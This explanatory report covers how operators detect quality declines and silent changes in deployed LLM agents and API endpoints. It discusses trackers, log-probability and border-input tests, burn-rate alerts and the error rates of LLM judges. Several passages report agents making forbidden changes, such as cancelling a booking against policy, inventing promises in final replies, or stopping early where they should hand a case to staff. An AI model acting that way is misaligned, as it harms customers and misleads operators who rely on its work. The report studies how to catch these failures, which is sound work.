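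In the same discussion, Ofir Press, who co-authored the original SWE-bench, wrote that much of the movement could come from running only 50 tasks once a day, and that he would run 300 tasks five or ten times a day and average the scores. Five runs would lower the daily threshold to about 2.5 points and ten would lower it to about 1.8, at a cost of $3,000 to $9,000 a day at MarginLab's estimated prices. Press also mentioned overloaded servers as a source of variation, and someone replied that a tracker *should* measure that, since users experience it too. An operator should include busy hours to measure what customers receive, but try to separate out their effect when checking whether the model has changed.

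Thariq, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, also replied, saying that the company had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. When another user asked about internal tests for such declines, he said that Anthropic had them, but that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for varied tasks. He added that the team had since added tests for this fault.

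The fault's dates fit the alert poorly, although many readers took the fault as confirmation. A four-point fall over 655 trials means about 26 fewer successes than expected. The fault can have affected at most three daily runs, or 150 trials, so it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by about 17 points to explain the whole fall. A drop of that size would have crossed even the tracker's daily threshold. The fault may have contributed, but the rest of the fall was either chance or something Anthropic did not mention.

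The tracker then missed a decline that users noticed. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), an essay of 7 April, notes that the tracker still showed a "Nominal" status while users were complaining. Anthropic later confirmed that two of its three changes that spring were in effect at the time. One was the lower default for reasoning effort. If this reduced the score by only a point or two, the drop would have been below even the monthly threshold. The other was the lost-reasoning bug in sessions resumed after an hour. A benchmark that works through each task without a break would never trigger it, so *d* was probably zero for this fault.

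In one of Anthropic's tests, the third change, the word limits of 16 April, lowered the score by 3%. If it had lowered the tracker's score by the same amount, MarginLab would have needed about 2,200 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, even with a perfectly known baseline. At 50 trials a day, that would have taken about six weeks, but Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

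## Checking whether the model behind an API has changed

The airline needs several hundred graded conversations to detect a three-point decline, because each conversation yields only a pass or a fail. It costs less to check whether the endpoint still serves the same model in the same way. The operator sends a fixed request, compares the replies with earlier replies to the same request, and looks for any difference, good or bad. This takes no test cases, mock tools or judge. The cheapest methods use one-letter requests and cost between 14 cents and a few dollars a year per endpoint.

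### Early comparisons

Researchers first looked for changes by giving two versions of a model the same questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 no longer worked through the problem, even though the prompt told it to think step by step. Its answers averaged four characters, down from 638 in March, and it called nearly every number composite.

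Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the first version of the study tested only primes, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 100%. The essay added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly guessed "composite". The accuracy figures above come from a revised test in which half the numbers were composite, and the March version still did much better on it.

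Both results can be right because the two tests used different composites. The essay left out those with a factor below 30. About 95% of the composites in the study's range have such a factor, so the study's revised test consisted largely of easy cases such as 16,450. GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, but the evidence that it had lost an ability is much weaker. A company whose prompts relied on step-by-step answers would have had a problem either way.

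OpenAI had labelled these versions as different. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) addresses the harder case, in which the label stays the same. The method collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the endpoint, and as many from a reference, such as a copy of the model on the tester's own hardware or the same endpoint at an earlier date. It then counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same character in the same position. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should agree about as often as answers within one set.

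In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the cost adds up if an operator repeats it every hour. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to services that resell access to well-known models, and cautions that a pass does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

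### Log probabilities and why they vary

A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to a possible next token. A token with a 61% probability has a log probability of about −0.5, and one with a 30% probability has a log probability of about −1.2. Some providers return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer.

Log probabilities contain far more information than the answer itself. Suppose a change lowers the probability of one token from 61% to 55%. Detecting this reliably from the chosen tokens alone would take about 1,100 replies from before the change and 1,100 from after. With the token's log probability, a handful of replies would be enough if that value were otherwise constant.

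The same request to an unchanged model can produce slightly different values, because the result of a long sum depends on the order in which the computer adds and rounds. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how it splits up the sums, so the values can differ between busy and quiet times. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the graphics chips also affect the values.

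An operator therefore has to check whether average values have moved by more than the usual variation, instead of raising an alarm whenever two values differ.

### Log probability tracking, step by step

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a monitoring method.

1. Send the endpoint the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and save the log probabilities that come back. Repeat until there are *N* replies.
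2. Do the same later, for a second set of *N* replies.
3. List every token that appears in either set. If a token is missing from one reply, fill in the lowest value in that reply, since the true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each set.
5. Calculate how far apart the averages are:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *n* is the number of tokens on the list, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are token *i*'s averages in the first and second sets.

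Suppose the airline collects four replies on Monday and four on Tuesday, and only two tokens appear in them.

| Token | Monday's replies | Average | Tuesday's replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.58, −0.60, −0.57, −0.61 | −0.59 |
| "Hello" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.05, −1.07, −1.03, −1.05 | −1.05 |

The averages differ by 0.09 and 0.15, so *S* is 0.12. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain this. If nothing changed overnight, the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" are arbitrary, and any other way of dividing the eight replies into two groups of four should give a similar *S*. Of the 70 possible divisions, only the real one and the same one with the labels swapped give a value as high as 0.12, so the probability of such a result by chance is 2/70, or about 3%. With more replies, there are too many divisions to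 try, so a computer tries a random sample.

The prompt "x" works even though it is unrelated to the airline agent's task, because retraining or compressing a model usually changes all of its weights, which shifts the output probabilities at least slightly for any prompt. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

### How small a change it detects

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 variants of a model. Some received 1 to 512 extra training steps, each on a single example. Others had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to the weights. The team applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 variants.

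They scored each method by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen comparison in which the model changed than to one in which it didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
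| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The first two intervals overlap considerably, so log probability tracking's overall advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. Log probability tracking was also much better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions needed one in 16 to be removed and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a light form of retraining that changes the weights much less.

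The $0.14 a year covers one request an hour. The benchmark used ten replies on each side of a comparison, so the airline would wait ten hours for a full set of new replies. Sending ten requests an hour would still cost only $1.40 a year.

### How often endpoints change

The low price allowed Chauvin and colleagues to monitor 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 replies with the 24 before, and counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means the listed tokens became, on average, about 2.7 times more or less likely. These figures therefore cover only large shifts, and would not include the invented change at the airline, which had an *S* of 0.12.

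| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
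| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **All** | **37** | **189** | **42.8** | **0.86** |

On average, an endpoint had a suspected change about once every 14 months. But 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. OpenAI's endpoints showed none in 6.9 endpoint-years, though their true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google.

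No provider confirmed any of the 37 detected changes. The researchers wrote to four providers about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one change was probably trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text. Two others appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same endpoint, so they may not be separate events. The statistical evidence that something changed is strong, given the 12-standard-deviation threshold, but nobody outside these companies knows what changed or whether it made any customer's results worse.

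### Border inputs

Log probability tracking works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models through one API, 23% of working endpoints (164 of 710) returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method that needs only the token the model chooses.

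A border input is a prompt after which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. The model scores every token, and the temperature *T* determines how strongly it favours the higher score. If two tokens are in contention and the first leads by a gap *g*, the model chooses it with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*g*/*T*))

When two tokens are exactly tied, each comes up half the time at any temperature above zero. If a tiny change to the model then puts the first token's logit 0.01 above the second's, its share at a temperature of 1 rises to 50.25%, and noticing the change would take roughly 250,000 replies. At a temperature of 0.001, its share rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces one.

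An ordinary prompt is useless for detecting a change. If one token already leads by 2, the model chooses it every time at a low temperature, both before and after the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general result, which for two tokens implies that the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*². As *T* approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit if the tokens are tied. Otherwise it falls to zero, because *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks faster than 1/*T*² grows.

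Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but real models round their scores to a few digits, and the small variations between batches tip near-ties one way or the other. To find border inputs, the operator sends each of many one-token prompts three times at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. It then sends each of those prompts 50 times to record the usual mix of answers.

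For each later check, the researchers send five border inputs three times each and measure how far the mix of answers has moved. Raising an alarm whenever one of the usual answers fails to appear would be simpler, but it would cause false alarms in 76% of checks. Even if nothing has changed, three replies to an input with two equally likely answers all match a quarter of the time, and any one of the five inputs could set off the alarm. Averaging over the five inputs reduces this problem, and so does waiting to see whether the shift lasts.

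On an extended version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The closest alternative that also uses only the model's output, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached an AUC of 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

### B3IT and a rival on live endpoints

The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts, they found at least one on 73% of the endpoints. With 2,000 prompts, and including models that always reason before they answer, they found at least one on 78%. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token.

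The monitoring trial was smaller and used an earlier list of endpoints. For 23 days the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day. They counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more, so an operator using this rule learns of a change after four days at the earliest. They found eight changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year. This is nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the endpoints and the rule were different, and eight changes is a small sample.

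A public record confirms one of the eight. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. Its documentation describes this as "Same lineage, upgraded version". Chauvin calls the new model "entirely different" in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. Under Together AI's policy, an endpoint switches to an upgraded model after three days' notice, and customers who want the old one can rent a dedicated endpoint. An operator who read the notices would have learned of the change before any monitor could detect it. The model name in the operator's settings stayed the same, so it would not have alerted anyone who missed the notices.

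Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, a system that sends the same fixed prompts to every endpoint. Nobody has to search for border inputs or replace them after a change, but each check takes 800 short requests instead of 15. In trials on their own server, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and a compressed model at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms in these trials.

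On live endpoints, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In November 2025, DeepInfra's endpoint for the Kimi K2 model set off an alarm at nearly every check, while the endpoint run by the model's creator, Moonshot, set off none. A count of changes is not very informative for an endpoint like DeepInfra's, because its behaviour is never stable long enough to provide a baseline.

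### What to do when the endpoint has changed

An alarm shows that an endpoint has changed, but not whether it has got worse. Parasail's new hardware may not have affected any customer, and GPT-3.5 got much better at recognising primes. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the size of a change and its effect on programming scores, with size explaining about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy moved. Chauvin considers small changes acceptable as long as providers disclose them, so that customers can check whether their own uses are affected.

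The alarm is useful mainly for deciding when to test. Eight runs of the airline's suite usually catch a three-point decline, but together they cost roughly $12, so repeating them every morning costs more than $4,000 a year. If the airline makes those runs only after an endpoint alarm, and its endpoint changes about once a year, the yearly cost falls to about $12. The airline also knows roughly when the change happened, so it can compare results from before and after that date. It should monitor the endpoint of its LLM judge in the same way, since a change there can lower an agent's scores even if the agent is working as well as before.

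This saving applies only to declines caused by a change at the endpoint. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 did not affect the API, so an endpoint check would have detected none of them. It would also not detect a renamed field in the booking system or a new kind of customer request, so the daily run has to continue whether or not the endpoint has changed.

Monitoring would also miss some faults at the provider. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a monitor sending one request an hour would have encountered it about once every five days, too rarely to move a 24-hour average. A fault that appears only in long conversations may leave the first token after "x" unchanged. Log probabilities describe the model's calculation before the software selects a token, so they might not be affected by a fault in that selection step, like the one that made Claude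 drop its most likely token. B3IT has a better chance of catching such a fault because it reads the selected token.

Providers can also make monitoring harder, deliberately or not. On 24 September 2025, requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to fail if they asked for fewer than 16 tokens of output, though OpenAI's own API still accepted them. A dishonest provider could recognise the one-letter prompts and answer them from an unchanged copy of the model. Chauvin and colleagues think this unlikely, because being caught would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. An operator worried about this can occasionally use a different short prompt, with its own baseline.

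## Monitoring live work and estimating the failures nobody reports

Scheduled runs and endpoint checks cannot show how the agent handles requests that nobody anticipated, so the airline also has to examine the tasks customers give it. A test case specifies the correct outcome, such as refusing the refund, but after a live conversation a person or a program has to work out what the agent should have done.

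### What a live agent leaves behind

The basic record is a trace, a log of every message, tool call and tool result in one task. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) describes how commercial monitoring platforms collect traces along with costs, response times, quality grades and user feedback. The platforms also count users, but an operator can't tell from a fall in usage why people left.

Rule checks, such as the search for cancellations without an identity check, are the cheapest use of a trace and can run within seconds. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what such rules miss. The study simulated a refund desk and created 300 faulty runs, each by changing one thing in a correct run. Eight rules about amounts, identity and the order of steps caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. In one missed type, the agent looked up the order a second time when it should have read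 the refund policy. In the other, it invented a promise in its final reply, such as the cancellation of a subscription that was not in the records. A stricter rule that required an exact sequence of steps caught all 50 of the wrong look-ups, but when a real model ran the desk, it also flagged 27 of the 47 conversations that the original rules had passed.

Customers also provide evidence of failures, often without meaning to complain, when they correct the agent ("no, the *return* flight") or come back two days later with the same problem. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a detector for coding agents that compares whatever the user types with short descriptions of good practice and of mistakes the user has flagged before. The detector reached an AUC of 0.83, although another language model supplied the labels for that test. In daily use, many false alerts came from automated messages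 that the detector processed as the user's own words, and Wang had to filter those messages out. Such a detector will probably miss new kinds of mistakes because it depends on its list of descriptions.

The share of conversations that the agent hands to staff is harder to interpret, because a fall can be worse than a rise. When a real model ran Mohammadi's refund desk for 60 conversations, the checks found 13 failures. In all 13, the agent stopped too early when it should have passed the case to a person. On a dashboard, these failures would have appeared as fewer hand-offs, which a manager might have mistaken for an improvement.

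Finally, staff can read a random sample of finished tasks. This is slow and expensive, but it can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. The delays below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Signal | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check on the trace | Seconds | Anything without a rule |
| Correction by the customer | Seconds to minutes | Mistakes the customer can't see, or welcomes |
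| Verdict of an LLM judge | Minutes to hours | Failures that read well |
| Change in the hand-off rate | Days | Cases the agent wrongly kept, unless someone looks for a fall |
| Repeat contact | Days | Customers who give up |
| Sample graded by staff | Days | Rare failures outside the sample |
| Consequence in the world | Weeks or longer | Failures that cost nobody anything visible |

For some agents, only the last row gives a firm answer. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents. One team, in insurance, learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

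### A target for task success

Once each finished task has a verdict, the operator can set a service level objective for the success rate. If the online retailer with 10,000 tasks a day sets a target of 98% over 30 days, its error budget is 2% of 300,000 tasks, or 6,000 failures.

The burn rate measures how fast failures consume this budget. It equals the failure rate divided by the allowed failure rate, so a burn rate of 1 uses up the budget exactly at the end of the period. If the agent starts to fail on 6% of tasks, the burn rate is 6/2 = 3. The retailer then has 600 failures a day and uses up its 30-day budget in 10 days.

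A burn-rate alert averages over a time window. With a short window, it goes off during brief disturbances that hardly affect the budget, while with a long one it continues well after engineers have fixed the problem. In an example from Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, an alert with a 36-hour window goes off about two minutes into a complete outage and continues for the next 36 hours. Google therefore pairs each long window with a short one a twelfth as long, and sends an alert only when both exceed the threshold. The long window shows that the problem is large enough to matter, and the short one shows that it is still happening. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* applies the same method in a commercial monitoring product.

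| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Failure rate at a 98% target | Budget spent at the alert | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 28.8% | 2% | Page |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 12% | 5% | Page |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 6% | 10% | Ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 2% | 10% | Ticket |

If the agent rarely failed before, the delay until an alert is the length of its long window multiplied by the threshold failure rate and divided by the actual one. A total failure triggers the first alert after 1 hour × 28.8/100, or about 17 minutes. A 6% failure rate is below both paging thresholds and equal to the third threshold, so whether the third alert goes off depends on chance. At that rate, the fourth alert opens a ticket after 3 days × 2/6, or one day.

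So an agent that will exhaust its monthly error budget in 10 days does not page anyone. That is sensible for most failures, since an engineer who reads the ticket the next morning still has most of the budget left. But costly failures need their own stricter objective, just as they need their own limits in a test suite. With a 99.9% target for completed identity checks, a 6% failure rate is a burn rate of 60 and triggers a page within about 15 minutes.

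### When there are few graded tasks

These alerts need many verdicts quickly. If the airline relies on staff who grade 50 tasks a day, the one-hour window contains about two. One failure then gives an hourly failure rate of 50% and a burn rate of 25, which is high enough to trigger a page. An agent that fails 2% of the time, as its target allows, would trigger a page about once a day.

The same 50 verdicts are more useful over 24 hours. The alert for a burn rate of 3 requires at least four failures, which happens on about 2% of days for an agent at its target and about 35% of days for an agent that fails 6% of the time. The airline would have to drop the two-hour window, which contains only about four graded tasks. The sequential tests used for scheduled runs suit results that arrive this slowly better than a fixed window does.

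For services with low traffic, Google suggests pooling related services, accepting a lower target or a longer window, or changing the product so that a single failure does less harm. It also suggests generating artificial requests, which for an agent means scheduled test runs, but warns that successful artificial requests will hide a fault that affects only real users. An operator should therefore keep test results out of the live success rate. If the retailer has 500 live tasks a day with 6% failures and adds 1,500 passing tests, the combined failure rate is 1.5%, well within the target.

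### An LLM judge as a measuring instrument

A judge can grade all 10,000 of the retailer's daily tasks, which staff cannot. But it makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of correct tasks that it flags. If the true failure rate is *π*, the share of all tasks that the judge flags is

*p* = *πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*

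With 2% true failures, 80% sensitivity and 3% false positives, *p* = 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.54%. The results for the retailer's daily traffic are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct tasks | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 454 | 9,546 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 454 flags, about 35%, mark real failures, because correct tasks outnumber failures by 49 to one. The judge also misses one failure in five. A retailer that treated the flagged rate as the failure rate would believe its agent failed more than twice as often as it does.

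If the operator knows *s* and *f*, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

*π* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.0454 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03) = 0.0154/0.77, or 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in *s* and *f*. (They estimate the share of correct answers, so the two error rates swap roles in their version.)

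That uncertainty is a serious problem when failures are rare. If the false-positive rate, *f*, is 2%, a flagged rate of 4.54% means that 3.3% of tasks fail. If *f* is 4%, only 0.7% do. Measuring *f* on 200 correct tasks gives an estimate with a standard error of 1.2 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected failure rate then has a standard error of about 1.5 points, nearly as large as the 2% failure rate itself, even if the judge reads every task. Staff could get a smaller standard error, 1.0 point, by grading 200 random tasks themselves and ignoring the judge.

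A judge like this one is much better for finding failures than for counting them. Someone who reads its 454 flagged tasks will find 160 failures, whereas 454 tasks picked at random would contain about nine. To estimate the total, the operator can also read a random sample of the tasks the judge passed. Suppose staff check all 454 flags and 500 of the other 9,546 tasks, and find two failures among the 500. That suggests the judge missed 2 × 9,546/500, or about 38 failures, for a total of 198. With only two failures in the sample, the range is wide, from roughly 165 to 300, but the estimate doesn't depend on an assumed error rate for the judge. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends audits of this type, in which every task has a known probability of selection. Some companies already do something similar. In two of the cases that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe, the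 judge sends answers with low confidence scores to experts, who also check a random share of the rest.

### What judges catch in agent transcripts

The 80% and 3% above are invented, and measured values vary widely. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts on 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations with the benchmark's own check of the final database. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% and passed 92.3% of the conversations that failed the check.

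In one case, a customer asked for a cancellation that the airline's policy did not allow. The agent cancelled the booking anyway, and the judge passed the polite conversation. Human graders confirmed 11 forbidden changes like this in a sample of 120 conversations, and the original judge passed all 11. Stronger models did better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught five of the 11 without the policy document. With the document it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the graders considered entirely correct.

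| Study | Detector | Failures caught | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im | GPT-4.1-mini, full transcript | 1 of 11 | 1 of 55 |
| Im | GPT-5.6 Sol, full transcript | 5 of 11 | 11 of 55 |
| Im | GPT-5.6 Sol, transcript and policy | 11 of 11 | 40 of 55 |
| Im | Rule comparing expected and actual changes | 11 of 11 | 2 of 55 |
| Mohammadi | Small judge, request and reply only | 184 of 300 | 33 of 100 |
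| Mohammadi | Same model, told to check every step | 257 of 300 | 0 of 100 |
| Mohammadi | Step-checking judge, real model's runs | 6 of 13 | 4 of 47 |

Im's rule flags a conversation if the agent changed the database when it shouldn't have, or didn't when it should have. It doesn't use a language model. The benchmark specifies whether each task calls for a change, but a company would have to work that out itself. For an airline cancellation, the answer depends on the fare. The rule also can't detect whether the agent made the right change. The graders found 53 wrong decisions about changing data, and the rule caught 24 of them. Most of the others were necessary changes made with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

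Mohammadi's results show why a judge needs to see the steps. If a fault leaves the final reply unchanged, a judge that reads only the reply sees the same text as it would for a correct run. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of such faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was responding to the kind of request rather than the fault. When told to check every step, the same model caught all 200 of these faults. But it caught only nine of the 50 invented promises, and eight of those nine used the same sentence. A majority vote of three runs did not help, because the runs mostly missed the same cases.

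The last row of the table suggests that detection rates for planted faults can overstate those for real ones. The step-checking judge caught 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had planted, but only six of the 13 that a real model produced. Zero flags in 100 correct runs is also consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of tasks were faulty, only 55% of flags would be right.

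Sometimes the judge detects a failure and the software around it discards the result. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated conversations to test a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100, human review confirmed 23 defects and the automated quality gate flagged nothing. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or the confirmation of an order. The judge's form offered only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores and reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. An operator can fix this with little work by adding the missing categories and connecting them to an alert.

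Other studies report far better results. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that a judge agreed with human graders on 97 of 100 runs by phone-operating agents. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. In both studies the judge assessed narrow, explicit criteria one at a time, while Im's judge had to decide whether a whole conversation had gone well. This probably explains much of the difference in results.

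Agreement also overstates how well a judge detects failures when most tasks succeed. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a judge that passes everything agrees with the graders on 98% of tasks but catches no failures. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge and a formal rule check agreed on whether the evidence supported the answer in 77.6% of 1,917 traces. Chance would have produced about 75% agreement, because both usually answered no, and the kappa was only 0.09. Operators should therefore ask for sensitivity and false positives separately.

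Human grades contain errors too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graders agreed on 88.4% of runs. Im's two graders agreed on only 65% of conversations when they judged compliance with the airline's or shop's policy, and on 74% after a meeting to clarify the criterion. If staff can't agree on what the policy requires, the airline probably needs to rewrite the policy before improving the judge.

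### When the correction goes out of date

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of failures changes, provided that *s* and *f* stay the same. That assumption is least likely to hold just after the agent changes. For example, a provider's update might make the retailer's agent wordier, and the judge might wrongly flag more of its work as a result, raising the false-positive rate from 3% to 5%. If the agent still fails on 2% of tasks, the flagged rate rises to 6.5%, and the old correction turns this into an estimated failure rate of 4.5%, more than double the true rate.

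Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on exam questions. The correction's denominator, *s* − *f*, measures how well a judge separates right from wrong. It was 0.77 in the retailer's example, but when one judge graded biology answers, it was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. Fiedler shows that errors from reusing the same correction grow as the denominator shrinks. In biology, they were large enough to support a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. The questions were not agent tasks, but *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* also finds that a judge's error rates for one agent do not in general apply to another.

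A change in the flagged rate is therefore a reason to read transcripts. After any known change to the model, prompt or tools, the operator should have staff grade a fresh random sample before trusting the corrected figure again. The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing, as in Zhang and colleagues' batch of 100, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true failure rate.

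### Estimating failures that nobody found

Two independent detectors can give a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch are marked. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes its use in software inspections, where two reviewers look for defects in the same code.

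Suppose staff and a judge separately examine the same set of finished tasks, and people then check the judge's flags and discard the false alarms. The staff have found 60 failures and the judge 90, and 30 of these are the same. The judge therefore found half of the failures that the staff found. If it also found half of *all* failures, its 90 are half of the total, which must be 180. In general, if the detectors find *n*₁ and *n*₂ failures and share *m*, the estimate is

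*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m* = 60 × 90/30 = 180

Together they found 60 + 90 − 30 = 120 different failures, so about 60 remain that neither found. If these are the operator's only two detectors, its undetected-failure rate is 60/180, or 33%. Chance alone makes the estimated total of 180 uncertain by about 40 in either direction.

The calculation assumes that a failure the staff missed is no harder for the judge to detect than one they found. In practice, the same failures are often hard for both to detect. Suppose there were also 120 failures, besides those 180, in which the agent politely broke a rule that appears nowhere in the transcript or the grading instructions. Neither detector can find these. The counts are still 60, 90 and 30, and the estimated total is still 180, but the true total is 300. The number of unseen failures is 180, three times the estimated 60. Less extreme overlaps in difficulty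 also make the estimate too low, though by less, because they increase the share of failures that both detectors find.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, two people independently read 80 conversations and flagged 15 and 9, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 15 × 9/8, or about 17, only one more than the 16 they found between them. The true total is probably higher, because both people read the same transcripts with the same instructions and so were likely to miss the same subtle faults. Two runs of one judge would give an even less reliable estimate. Of the 42 invented promises that Mohammadi's three-run vote missed, 32 were missed in all three runs.

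A better pair of detectors uses different evidence, such as customers' reports and a check of the database. But detectors that specialise too much cause the opposite error. If a rule finds only skipped identity checks and customers report only wrong charges, the two will share almost no cases and the formula will give far too high a total. The retailer can reduce both errors by estimating each type of failure separately. It can also plant known failures in the reviewers' queue and count how many they find, although these may be easier to spot than real ones, as Mohammadi's early stops were.

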